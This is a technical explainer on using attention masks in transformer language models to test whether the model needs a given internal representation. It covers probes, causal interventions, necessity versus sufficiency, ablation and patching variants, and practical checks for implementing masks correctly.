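# Attention masking as a test of whether a transformer needs an internal representation

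## How information moves between positions in a transformer

Attention masking tests whether a transformer uses a particular piece of information that it holds. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. As a transformer processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers for every word. Researchers can often recover facts about the text from these numbers, such as a word's grammatical role, but this does not show that the network relies on those facts. In attention masking, a researcher cuts chosen links that carry information between words inside the network, runs it again on the same text, and measures the change in performance.

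### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) uses the example "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". If each word is one token (real vocabularies often split names further), "Beats" is at position 1 and "by" is at position 5. The model predicts the next token from the numbers at the last position. The words that identify the company are at positions 1 and 2, so information about them has to reach position 5 before the model produces its answer.

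The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token. It then passes all the vectors through a stack of $L$ layers. The two models that Geva and colleagues studied, a version of GPT-2 and GPT-J, have 48 and 28 layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward network). Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

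$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_i^{0}$ is the token's starting vector. The terms $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers of layer $\ell$ at that position. The equation leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling of each vector that keeps training stable.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each position has its own stream, and whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. After the last layer, a prediction head converts the vector at position 5 into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

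### The attention formula

An attention sublayer consists of $H$ attention heads that work in parallel. For each pair of positions, a head computes a weight that determines how much the first position takes from the second. Call them the reading position $r$ and the source position $c$. The link between them, in a given layer and head, is an attention connection; many papers call it an attention edge. The weight on it is

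$$A_{rc}^{\ell,h} = \operatorname{softmax}_c\!\left(\frac{q_r^{\ell,h}\cdot k_c^{\ell,h}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{rc}^{\ell,h}\right)$$

and the output of the whole sublayer at the reading position is

$$a_r^{\ell} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{N} A_{rc}^{\ell,h}\, v_c^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h}$$

The index $h$ runs over heads and $N$ is the number of tokens. Each head multiplies the residual stream from the previous layer by three learned matrices to get shorter vectors, the query $q_r$ at position $r$ and the key $k_c$ and value $v_c$ at position $c$. The dot product of query and key scores how well the two positions match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights for one reading position add up to one. The learned matrix $W_O$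 converts the weighted values back to the full length $d$ so that the sublayer can add them to the stream.

Suppose one head at "by" gives a weight of 0.6 to "Music" and 0.2 to "owned", and splits the remaining 0.2 among the other three positions. This head then adds a mixture of five value vectors to the stream at "by", with the largest coefficient on the vector from "Music".

The mask term $M_{rc}$ is either zero, which leaves the score unchanged, or minus infinity. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, a masked connection gets a weight of exactly zero. Models that generate text need this mask during training because otherwise a position could read from the token it is supposed to predict. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores for all later positions to minus infinity. In the example, "Music" can read from "Beats" and from itself, but "Beats" cannot read from "Music".

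The subscripts in these formulas show where positions exchange information. In the attention output, the sum over $c$ brings in vectors from other positions. The MLP sublayer has no such sum:

$$m_i^{\ell} = \sigma\!\left((x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\,W_{\text{in}}^{\ell}\right)W_{\text{out}}^{\ell}$$

with two learned matrices and a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ that acts on each number separately. Only the subscript $i$ appears. GPT-J feeds $x_i^{\ell-1}$ alone into its MLP, which changes the arithmetic but brings in no other position. The same is true of the token lookup, the normalization and the prediction head, and Li and Guo (2026), in *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, accordingly leave all of these out of their graph of information flow. If one removed the attention sublayers, the model would have nothing to go on at position 5 except the word "by" and its place in the sequence.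 It would predict the same next word for "Beats Music is owned by" as for "The house they stood by".

Information can also travel between positions in several steps. In a two-layer model, information about "Beats" can reach "by" along five routes: it can move directly in the first layer and then stay there, stay at "Beats" and move in the second layer, or pass through any one of the three positions in between. Li and Guo represent the permitted connections of one layer as a table of zeros and ones, with ones on the diagonal because the residual stream carries each position forward to itself. Multiplying together one copy of the table per layer shows which inputs can reach which outputs. The number of routes grows quickly with depth. With five tokens and 48 layers, 249,900 routes lead from the first position to the last, counting only which position the information occupies after each layer.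 Cutting one connection in one layer therefore closes very few of them.

### Holding information and using it

Here, a representation is information encoded in the activations at some position and layer. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, as opposed to its learned weights. The information available depends on both position and layer. In the example, no layer can encode the full name "Beats Music" at position 1, because position 1 cannot read from position 2. The two words can first be combined at position 2, "Music". At "by", the starting vector contains nothing about the company, but the vector at that position may contain a good deal about it twenty layers later.

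The usual tool for finding a representation is a probe, a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict some property from activations. To test whether a model encodes that the subject is a company, researchers could collect sentences about companies and about people, record the residual stream at the last token of each name in some layer, and train a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the property is decodable at that position and layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a very accurate probe establishes only a correlation between activations and labels. Researchers add the classifier themselves, and the model may have no component that detects the same pattern.

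In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared what probes can detect in BERT, an early transformer that reads in both directions, with what the model uses to predict words. They trained linear probes for six grammatical and naming properties. For each property, they then removed from the final vectors every direction that a linear probe could use, and measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it to 62%, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word prediction accuracy. The phrase-boundary result applies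 only to the final vectors, and Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Later work finds the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses in other kinds of model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The study used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation vector into many separate features, to identify the features the probe weights most heavily. Some of these also strongly affect the model's answers, and removing them flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relies on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Over five repetitions with resampled data, the averages were closer,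 at 10.5% for the shared features and 5.9% for the probe-only features, so the probe-only features had some effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a starker case, in which small models encode how deeply brackets are nested but perform almost as well when that information is removed.

A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, the count is easy to decode from the object positions in the final layer, where it no longer influences the output. In the middle layers, the same positions influence the output even though a probe can barely recover the count from them.

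Attention weights can mislead about where each position gets its information. The reading position receives the value vector multiplied by the attention weight and the output matrix, so a large weight on a very short value vector contributes little. Even a large contribution may lie in a direction that no later layer uses. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the debate over attention weights to two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often made little difference, while removing lightly attended ones was sometimes disastrous.

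In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) tested attention weights on sentences where the right answer is known to depend on a single word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for instance, only "pictures" determines whether the verb should be "do" or "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, but its raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the decisive word. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model whose inputs are numerical coefficients, many of them indexed by primes. The coefficient for 11 was among the two that received the most attention, but it was not among the ten with the largest measured causal effect. The coefficient for 31 had the largest effect and received almost no attention. Attention weights can still be a partial guide. In *Deneb-Vritra*,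 Khan, P and Shaik (2026) found that they tracked the effect of masking across layers, though not across heads.

Probes and attention weights describe a run of the model without changing it, so they cannot show that the model uses a piece of information. Showing that requires an intervention, where the researcher alters one part of the computation and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Ablation removes or replaces part of the computation. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, for example the vector at the company's name from a sentence about a different company. An attention mask is usually a narrower intervention than either of these, because it leaves the vectors at the source position in place and only prevents a chosen reading position from attending to them.

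### Origin of the method

The approach resembles gene knockout, in which biologists inactivate a gene and observe what changes in the organism. Geva and colleagues drew on this analogy, and on earlier interventions in a small version of GPT-2, when they introduced Attention Knockout. They reused the mask term that already keeps a language model from attending to later positions, setting it to minus infinity for chosen pairs of positions in every head of several neighboring layers. They then used the drop in the probability of the correct answer to locate the layers where the last position takes in information about the subject. At about the same time, Mohebbi and colleagues developed value zeroing, which replaces the source position's value vector with zeros. They scored each source by how far the vector at the reading position shifted, rather than by the effect on the model's prediction.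 Geva and colleagues regarded the two techniques as equivalent in what they block, but value zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged, whereas after a knockout the softmax spreads the lost weight over the remaining positions.

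## Stating the claim: necessary, sufficient, and for what

Geva and colleagues reported the effect of a knockout as a fall in the probability of the correct answer. To generalize this measurement, a researcher chooses a set of connections $\mathcal{C}$ to cut, the layers $\mathcal{W}$ in which to cut them, a dataset $D$ and a performance metric $f$, and then computes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[\,f(x) - f_{\mathcal{C},\mathcal{W}}(x)\,\right]$$

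Here $f(x)$ is the model's score on input $x$ without the mask, and $f_{\mathcal{C},\mathcal{W}}(x)$ is its score on the same input with the mask. The average difference $\Delta$ is the necessity effect. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.8 to "Apple" as the completion of "Beats Music is owned by", and that the probability drops to 0.3 when "by" can no longer attend to "Beats" or "Music" in layers 10 to 14. The effect for that prompt is 0.5.

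Papers differ in how they report this difference. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order and divides by the size of the intact score, so a negative number means the connection is helpful. The score is the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens. A fall from −0.5 to −1.0 therefore counts as −100%, while a fall from −5.0 to −5.5 counts as only −10%, although both multiply a typical token's probability by about 0.6. The study treats its magnitudes as comparable only within a single panel of results.

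### What the claim is relative to

A connection may be necessary for one task and irrelevant to another, so a necessity claim must specify the task and the inputs. Khan and colleagues wrote ten such claims for a model that chooses between named options, each with a description and a marker token. For each mask, they listed the reading positions, the source positions and the question it was meant to test. For example, cutting the marker off from its option's name tests whether the marker reads the name, and cutting the name off from the description tests whether the model links the two. They applied each mask in every head, either in four consecutive layers or in all of them.

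Asiaee (2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*) treats every reported effect as an average over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution changes the claim. Asiaee's simplest bound requires 738 independent runs to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs before looking at the results.

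Studies also differ in how large an effect they require before calling a component "necessary". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component necessary if replacing its activations with their average reduces the model's preference for the grammatical continuation almost to zero. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) likewise requires that ablation remove the behavior. Many masking studies require only a statistically reliable drop in performance. Here "necessary" has this weaker meaning, so a claim of necessity includes the size of the drop.

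Researchers must also choose what replaces the removed part. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared two replacements for the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP at the last token. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", they replaced that output with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. Across their factual prompts, the model's answers were 2.3 times as sensitive to such swaps as to setting the output to zero. By zeroing alone, this MLP ranked ninth among 24 components. Guo and colleagues therefore do not treat their zeroing score as a universal measure of necessity.

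Finally, the definition of necessity keeps the weights and rules of the rest of the model fixed. Later activations still change, because every later layer recomputes its output from the altered residual stream.

### Four claims about the same mask

Researchers sometimes say that a successful mask shows the model "needs" some piece of information. This can mean any of at least four claims, each of which requires its own test.

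| Claim | In "Beats Music is owned by" | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| This direct connection is needed | "by" has to read from "Music" itself in the chosen layers | Mask that connection |
| This route is needed | Information about "Beats" has to pass through "Music" on its way to "by" | Alter what travels along that route and leave the others open |
| The information at this position is needed | The model needs what the vector at "Music" encodes, however it gets out | Remove or replace that information at the position |
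| This particular encoding is needed | The model needs the company's identity as stored along one direction of that vector | Erase that direction and keep the rest |

An attention mask directly tests only the claim about the connection. An experiment on vision-language models, which read image tokens and text tokens in one sequence, illustrates the difference. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that several such models answer worse when the question comes before the image than when it comes after. They then stopped the answer position in one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, from attending to the question in all 36 layers. With the question last, accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items fell from 58.8% to 53.2%. With the question first, accuracy barely changed, from 57.6% to 58.0%. Blocking attention to a random stretch of text of the same size changed accuracy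 by at most 0.8 percentage points in either order.

The mask left the question in the prompt, where other positions could still attend to it and pass its content on. Abhinandan and colleagues therefore limit the result to the answer position's direct attention to the question. This limit matters especially when the question comes first, because the image tokens can then attend to it, and their vectors did change in response to it. Cutting the answer position off from the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, but that mask blocked both the image and any information the image tokens had taken from the question. The model may have used the question even though masking the direct connection to it had no measurable effect.

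A claim about a route is harder to test with masks because masking a connection blocks all the information it carries from the source position. Masking attention from "by" to "Music" blocks the information "Music" received from "Beats", but also the information from "Music" itself. For such questions, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends path patching, in which only one chosen component receives an altered activation and the rest of the model receives the original.

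*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tests a route by which one part of a language model broadcasts a message to another. The researchers transplanted a message from a different run. This message could influence the receiver directly, by entering its state, or indirectly, by changing the queries the receiver uses to look up a record. Restoring only the original queries brought back the complete original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, even though the direct route stayed open. The route through the queries was therefore necessary for the transplanted message to have its effect.

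A researcher can test whether the information at a position is needed by extending the mask so that no later position reads from it from some layer onward. If performance falls, the later positions needed something from that source, but the test does not identify which piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a model processing "The Colosseum is in" holds many facts at once, including the language of the prompt, the landmark and the kind of statement. An ablation lowers performance if any of them matters. Of these three, patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If masking does not lower performance, the information may still be needed, because other positions may have copied it in earlier layers.

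A mask blocks the whole value vector, so it cannot distinguish one encoding from another. Testing an encoding requires erasing particular directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammatical properties in BERT. Even then, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a probe may find only the most predictive direction of a larger subspace, and that probes trained on different datasets may find different directions. If removing one direction does not reduce performance, the model may be using the others.

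### AND and OR

The tests so far remove something from a working model. To test sufficiency, a researcher starts from a model that fails, restores one part, and checks whether the correct behavior returns. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same component, as a pair of logic gates shows. Let 1 mean that a component or the output is as it should be, and 0 that it is not.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
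|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removal starts in the top row and changes one component to 0. With AND, the output fails, so A and B are each necessary. With OR, the output is unchanged, and neither component appears to matter. Restoration starts in the bottom row and changes one component to 1. With AND, nothing improves, so neither component is sufficient. With OR, restoring either one repairs the output. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND where a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR where two heads do the same job in parallel.

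An invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the AND case. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the model affects that score. The comparison input is a pair of random words.

Removal means running the model on "Nobel Peace" and inserting activations from the random words. The model stops predicting "Prize" if the researcher replaces the head's output, the word embeddings (the starting vectors) or the neuron's output, so removal identifies all three components. Restoration means running the model on the random words and inserting activations from "Nobel Peace". Restoring the head's output supplies "Nobel" but leaves a random second word, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves a random first word.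 Only restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because that activation was computed from both words. A researcher who ran only the restoration test could conclude that the neuron produces "Prize" on its own, and would miss the attention connection that supplies it with "Nobel".

Philosophers and computer scientists call the OR case overdetermination. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes two arsonists who each drop a match when one match is enough to start the fire. Removing either arsonist alone would not have prevented the fire, yet the paper counts each as an actual cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which allows other variables to be held fixed only at the values they actually had. Under this definition, the cause is the pair of matches,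 because removing one does not prevent the fire while the other still burns. The equivalent experiment in a transformer is to mask both connections at once.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap between the two tests. Let $Y_{cb}$ be the output score, where $c$ is 1 if the component has its activation from the original prompt and 0 if it has its activation from a corrupted one, and $b$ records the same for the rest of the model. Removal measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$ and restoration measures $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$. Subtracting one from the other leaves an interaction term:

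$$\text{removal} - \text{restoration} = Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00}$$

This equals 1 for AND and −1 for OR, and real components fall anywhere on the scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Restoring one head that copies the name raised the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 2.58 points on the model's raw output score, while removing the same head lowered the lead by only 0.29. The rankings of heads from the two tests also differed greatly on some tasks, though they agreed almost perfectly when the original and corrupted prompts differed by a single word.

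The gates are only a rough guide to what causes such a gap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found three heads with a negative interaction term, as expected for an OR gate. But removing the heads that these three were supposed to back up hardly changed the three heads' importance.

### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Removal and restoration can disagree even when components do not interact. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealized model in which several components, called carriers, each add a term to a score:

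$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

The model gives one answer if the score is positive and another if it is negative. The number $\alpha_i(x)$ measures how active carrier $i$ is on input $x$, $\beta_i$ is its fixed influence on the score, and $s_0(x)$ collects everything else. Take an input $x_A$ with a positive score and an input $x_B$ with a negative one. Copying carrier $i$ from the run on $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ changes the score by

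$$\beta_i\left[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\right]$$

whereas deleting the carrier changes it by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Patching therefore depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while ablation depends on the carrier's level at one of them, and neither quantity limits the other.

Khemais constructs a case in which patching any one carrier flips the answer, but ablating any one carrier does not. The case has three carriers, with each $\beta_i$ equal to 1, each $\alpha_i(x_A)$ equal to 1, each $\alpha_i(x_B)$ equal to −0.5, and $s_0$ equal to 0.5. The results on $x_B$ are as follows.

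| Intervention on $x_B$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Original |
| Patch one carrier | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Flipped |
| Ablate one carrier | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Original |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | Flipped |

Patching one carrier moves the score by 1.5, which is more than the margin of 1, while ablating one moves it by 0.5. Each carrier is therefore sufficient to change the answer, but none is necessary to keep it. A carrier can also be necessary without being sufficient. If its level is −2 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score from −1 to 1 and flips the answer. The model depends on this carrier even though the carrier does not help distinguish the two inputs.

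The theorem concerns edits to a model's weights, so it applies to attention masks only by analogy. Zeroing the value vector on one connection in one layer deletes a single term from a sum, as in the idealized model. A mask applied before the softmax also enlarges the remaining terms, and in both cases later layers respond in ways that a sum of fixed terms cannot capture. Khemais measured this departure in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Over 39 ablations, the additive model's predictions were less accurate where the interaction it leaves out was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The theorem shows that the two tests can give different results, but how often they do so in large language models is an empirical question.

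### Is necessity a counterfactual claim?

Joshi and colleagues object to calling something "necessary" on the basis of a measured effect. They rely on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, a hierarchy of causal questions in which evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the rung above. The lowest rung is association, such as whether attention to the subject correlates with correct answers. The middle rung is intervention, such as how far masking that attention lowers accuracy over a set of prompts. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern a particular case, such as whether the model would have failed on a prompt it answered correctly if the connection had been absent.

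Most ablation studies report an average, which belongs to the middle rung. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, such a study establishes that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S),\, x)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\left[p(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $do(h_S := \tilde h_S)$ means that the researcher has set the components $S$ to some other value. Necessity, as they define it, is a statement about one input $x_0$:

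$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The average could shift because a few prompts depend heavily on $S$ while the rest do not depend on it. Joshi and colleagues add that the shift does not show that $S$ is the only mechanism, since other pathways might produce the same behavior. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method supported.

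An average can also conceal changes in opposite directions. In the question-last experiment of Abhinandan and colleagues, the model answered 147 of 250 items correctly before the mask and 133 after it. It may have lost 14 correct answers and gained none, or lost 50 and gained 36. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives Pearl's formula for the quantity at issue, the probability of necessity:

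$$PN = \Pr\left([X \leftarrow 0](Y = 0) \mid X = 1,\ Y = 1\right)$$

For a mask, this is the share of correct answers that would have been wrong without the connection it blocks. The two totals alone allow any value from 10% (14 of 147) to 80% (117 of 147). The narrow confidence interval that Abhinandan and colleagues report suggests a value near the lower end, because the interval would have been wider if many answers had changed in both directions.

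A strong reply to Joshi and colleagues is that a researcher can run a network twice on the same input, once with the mask and once without, whereas nobody in a drug trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Asiaee notes that the input and the intervention fully determine a network's activations and output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls neural networks complete causal graphs for the same reason. The researcher therefore does not have to infer any hidden circumstances and can count the correct answers that the mask turns into wrong ones. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) takes a similar approach to vision-language models, recording for each example whether replacing a component disrupts the answer and whether restoring it recovers a correct one, and reporting the two rates.

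The reply works for a single forward pass. It turns the objection into a requirement that most masking studies could meet with data they already have, by reporting results for each prompt as well as the average. But it does not show that the same connection is necessary on other prompts, or specify what the second run should keep the same.

Random sampling complicates the comparison between an original and an altered model, because the scores for the next token are deterministic but the choice among tokens is not. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. It then uses the same random numbers for both models. This makes the comparison well defined, but other sampling methods can produce identical probabilities and give a different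 counterfactual text. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities themselves or by always choosing the most likely token.

A harder choice is whether to let the components after the mask respond to it. Suppose a backup head is inactive while the main head works and takes over when the main head fails. If the researcher masks the main head's connection and lets everything else respond, the answer stays the same and the connection appears unnecessary. If the researcher also holds the backup head at its original, inactive value, the model no longer gives that answer. Both results are repeatable, but the first run, which is what an ordinary attention mask does, tests whether the model as a whole can do without the connection, while the second tests whether the original computation relied on it.

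Rerunning the model also does not determine what should replace the removed part. Joshi and colleagues set it to zero in their formula, but Guo and colleagues found that a different replacement can change a component's apparent importance. Averaging activations over many prompts may produce a vector that no actual prompt would. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) avoids such states by changing the input and letting the unaltered network compute the consequences, but this method cannot cut a single link. A softmax mask replaces what it removes by increasing the remaining weights. In the earlier example, one head at "by" gave a weight of 0.6 to "Music" and 0.2 to "owned". Masking "Music" raises the weight on "owned" to 0.5, so the head passes on more of "owned" instead.

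## Building the mask: what to cut and what takes its place

A mask applied before the softmax is only one way to remove a connection, and the alternatives differ in what the reading position receives instead. The choice among them comes after another one, which is where to cut. Tvacke, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *IsoNet*, write a mask as a set $\mathcal{S}$ of triples, each made up of a head, a reading position and a source position:

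$$\text{score}_{h,r,c} \leftarrow \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } (h,r,c) \in \mathcal{S} \\ \text{score}_{h,r,c} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Their model classifies hand gestures from muscle and movement sensors, and one of their masks contains every connection between the two kinds of sensor. To fill in $\mathcal{S}$, a researcher chooses reading positions, source positions and heads. The researcher also chooses the layers, which the next section covers, and the stage of inference at which the mask applies.

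### Choosing the connections

If the answer is a single token, the reading position is usually the last position of the prompt. A longer answer has a reading position for each token. For example, if the model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple Inc.", it predicts "Inc." from the position of "Apple". Blocking attention only from "by" would therefore still let the model attend to "Beats Music" when it predicts "Inc." *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) blocks attention from both the final prompt position and the candidate answer's tokens that precede the one being scored.

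The source positions should include every token that carries the content, which means checking how the tokenizer has split the words. They may also need to include later tokens that have attended to the source. In the question-first experiment of Abhinandan and colleagues, extending the mask from the image to everything after the question increased the accuracy loss from 9.6 to 20.4 percentage points. The additional tokens could have carried information from the image, although a larger mask can also do more incidental damage. Many researchers leave the first token of the prompt unmasked because attention heads often give it a large weight whatever its content. *Cross-Prompt Reuse* excludes it from the masks on the rest of the prompt.

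A position can also attend to itself. Geva and colleagues masked this connection at the last position as a separate condition. The residual stream still carries that position's vector forward, so this mask removes only what the attention heads add from it.

Researchers usually mask all heads, because any of them might carry the information. Claims about a single head require more care with the code. Researchers normally intervene with a hook, a short function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy mistake, which is to place the hook on the output of the whole attention module. Each head writes to its own block of numbers, but the output matrix $W_O$ has already mixed the blocks by that point, so setting one block of the output to zero removes part of every head's contribution.

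For example, suppose two heads produce the numbers 3 and 1, and the output matrix turns these into their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head should leave 1 and −1. Setting the matrix's first output to zero leaves 0 and 2, which does not match the result of removing either head, so the hook has to act before the output matrix. In many recent models, several heads also share one set of keys and values, so editing a shared value vector affects all of them.

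### Prompt stage and generation stage

*DropKV* (2026) describes two stages in which a language model generates text. In the prompt stage, or prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one forward pass and caches their keys and values. In the generation stage, or decoding, it produces one token at a time. Each new token attends to the cached keys and values and adds its own. The model does not recompute the earlier ones.

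A mask applied only in the generation stage therefore does not remove information that later prompt tokens have already gathered from the masked tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", the positions of "is", "owned" and "by" could all attend to "Music" during the prompt stage, so their cached keys and values may reflect the company's identity. The mask also cannot change the first token of the answer, because the model predicts "Apple" from the vector at "by", which it computed in the prompt stage. From the second answer token onward, the mask blocks direct attention to "Beats" and "Music" but not to the positions that attended to them.

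In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in a practical setting, where someone discovers an error or a malicious instruction in a document the model has already processed. They found that deleting only that passage's cached keys and values and reusing the rest can fail completely. Exact removal keeps the cache for the tokens before the passage and reprocesses everything after it. The time this took rose 17.6-fold as the context grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

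Their lower-compute method replaces the passage's cached keys and values with learned ones, trained to counteract the traces the passage left in later positions. On the tasks used to train these replacements, the model behaved almost as if the passage had never been in its context. This is useful for a deployed assistant but unsuitable for testing whether the model uses a representation, since the traces are still there and the model may still be using them.

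The stage at which to apply the mask depends on the claim being tested. A researcher can mask the generation stage alone to test whether the model attends to the source as it generates the answer. Testing whether the answer depends on the source at all requires masking while the model processes the prompt, and the mask must block attention to the source from the later prompt positions as well as the last one. This still differs slightly from deleting the words, because the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

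### Applying the mask and checking it

In code, researchers often add a very large negative number to the chosen scores instead of minus infinity. *Why Can't They Remember?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses $-10^9$. Either value gives the masked sources a weight of exactly zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, provided the reading position has at least one unmasked source. If the mask covers every source, minus infinity leads to zero divided by zero. With $-10^9$ in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding removes the differences between the scores, so the head spreads its weight evenly over the masked sources. Either problem can occur at position 1, whose only source is itself.

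Four checks catch most errors:

1. Run the code with an empty mask. The output should match that of the unmodified model.
2. Inspect the weights in the first masked layer. The chosen ones should be zero, and the others should add up to one and keep their proportions to each other. In later layers the proportions will change, because the inputs to those layers have changed.
3. Compare the vectors at positions before the first reading position. In a model that reads only from left to right, they should be identical in every layer.
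4. Try a mask whose effect is known in advance.

*Cross-Prompt Reuse* includes a check of the last kind. It measures how changes made partway through the model, at an entity's token positions, affect the answer. If no later position can attend to those positions in the remaining layers, the changes cannot reach the answer. The effect disappeared entirely with this mask in place. Any remaining effect would have meant that the mask had missed a connection.

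Many fast attention routines never store the full table of weights, so the second check may require switching to a slower one.

### Ways to remove a connection

Suppose a head gives three sources the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their value vectors are the single numbers 4, 1 and −2. The output is

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 1.9$$

The table shows what happens to the output under different interventions on the first source.

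| Intervention | Weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4, 1, −2 | 1.9 |
| Minus infinity before the softmax | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 4, 1, −2 | −0.2 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 4, 1, −2 | −0.1 |
| Value set to zero | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 1, −2 | −0.1 |
| Penalty of log 0.5 added to the score | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 4, 1, −2 | 1.2 |
| Value replaced by a dataset mean of 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2, 1, −2 | 0.9 |
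| Contribution from a paired prompt | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 3, 1, −2 | 0.5 |

**Minus infinity before the softmax.** This tests what the head would produce if the source were not available to it. If the source had weight $a$ and value $v$, and the original output was $o$, the new output is

$$o' = \frac{o - a\,v}{1 - a}$$

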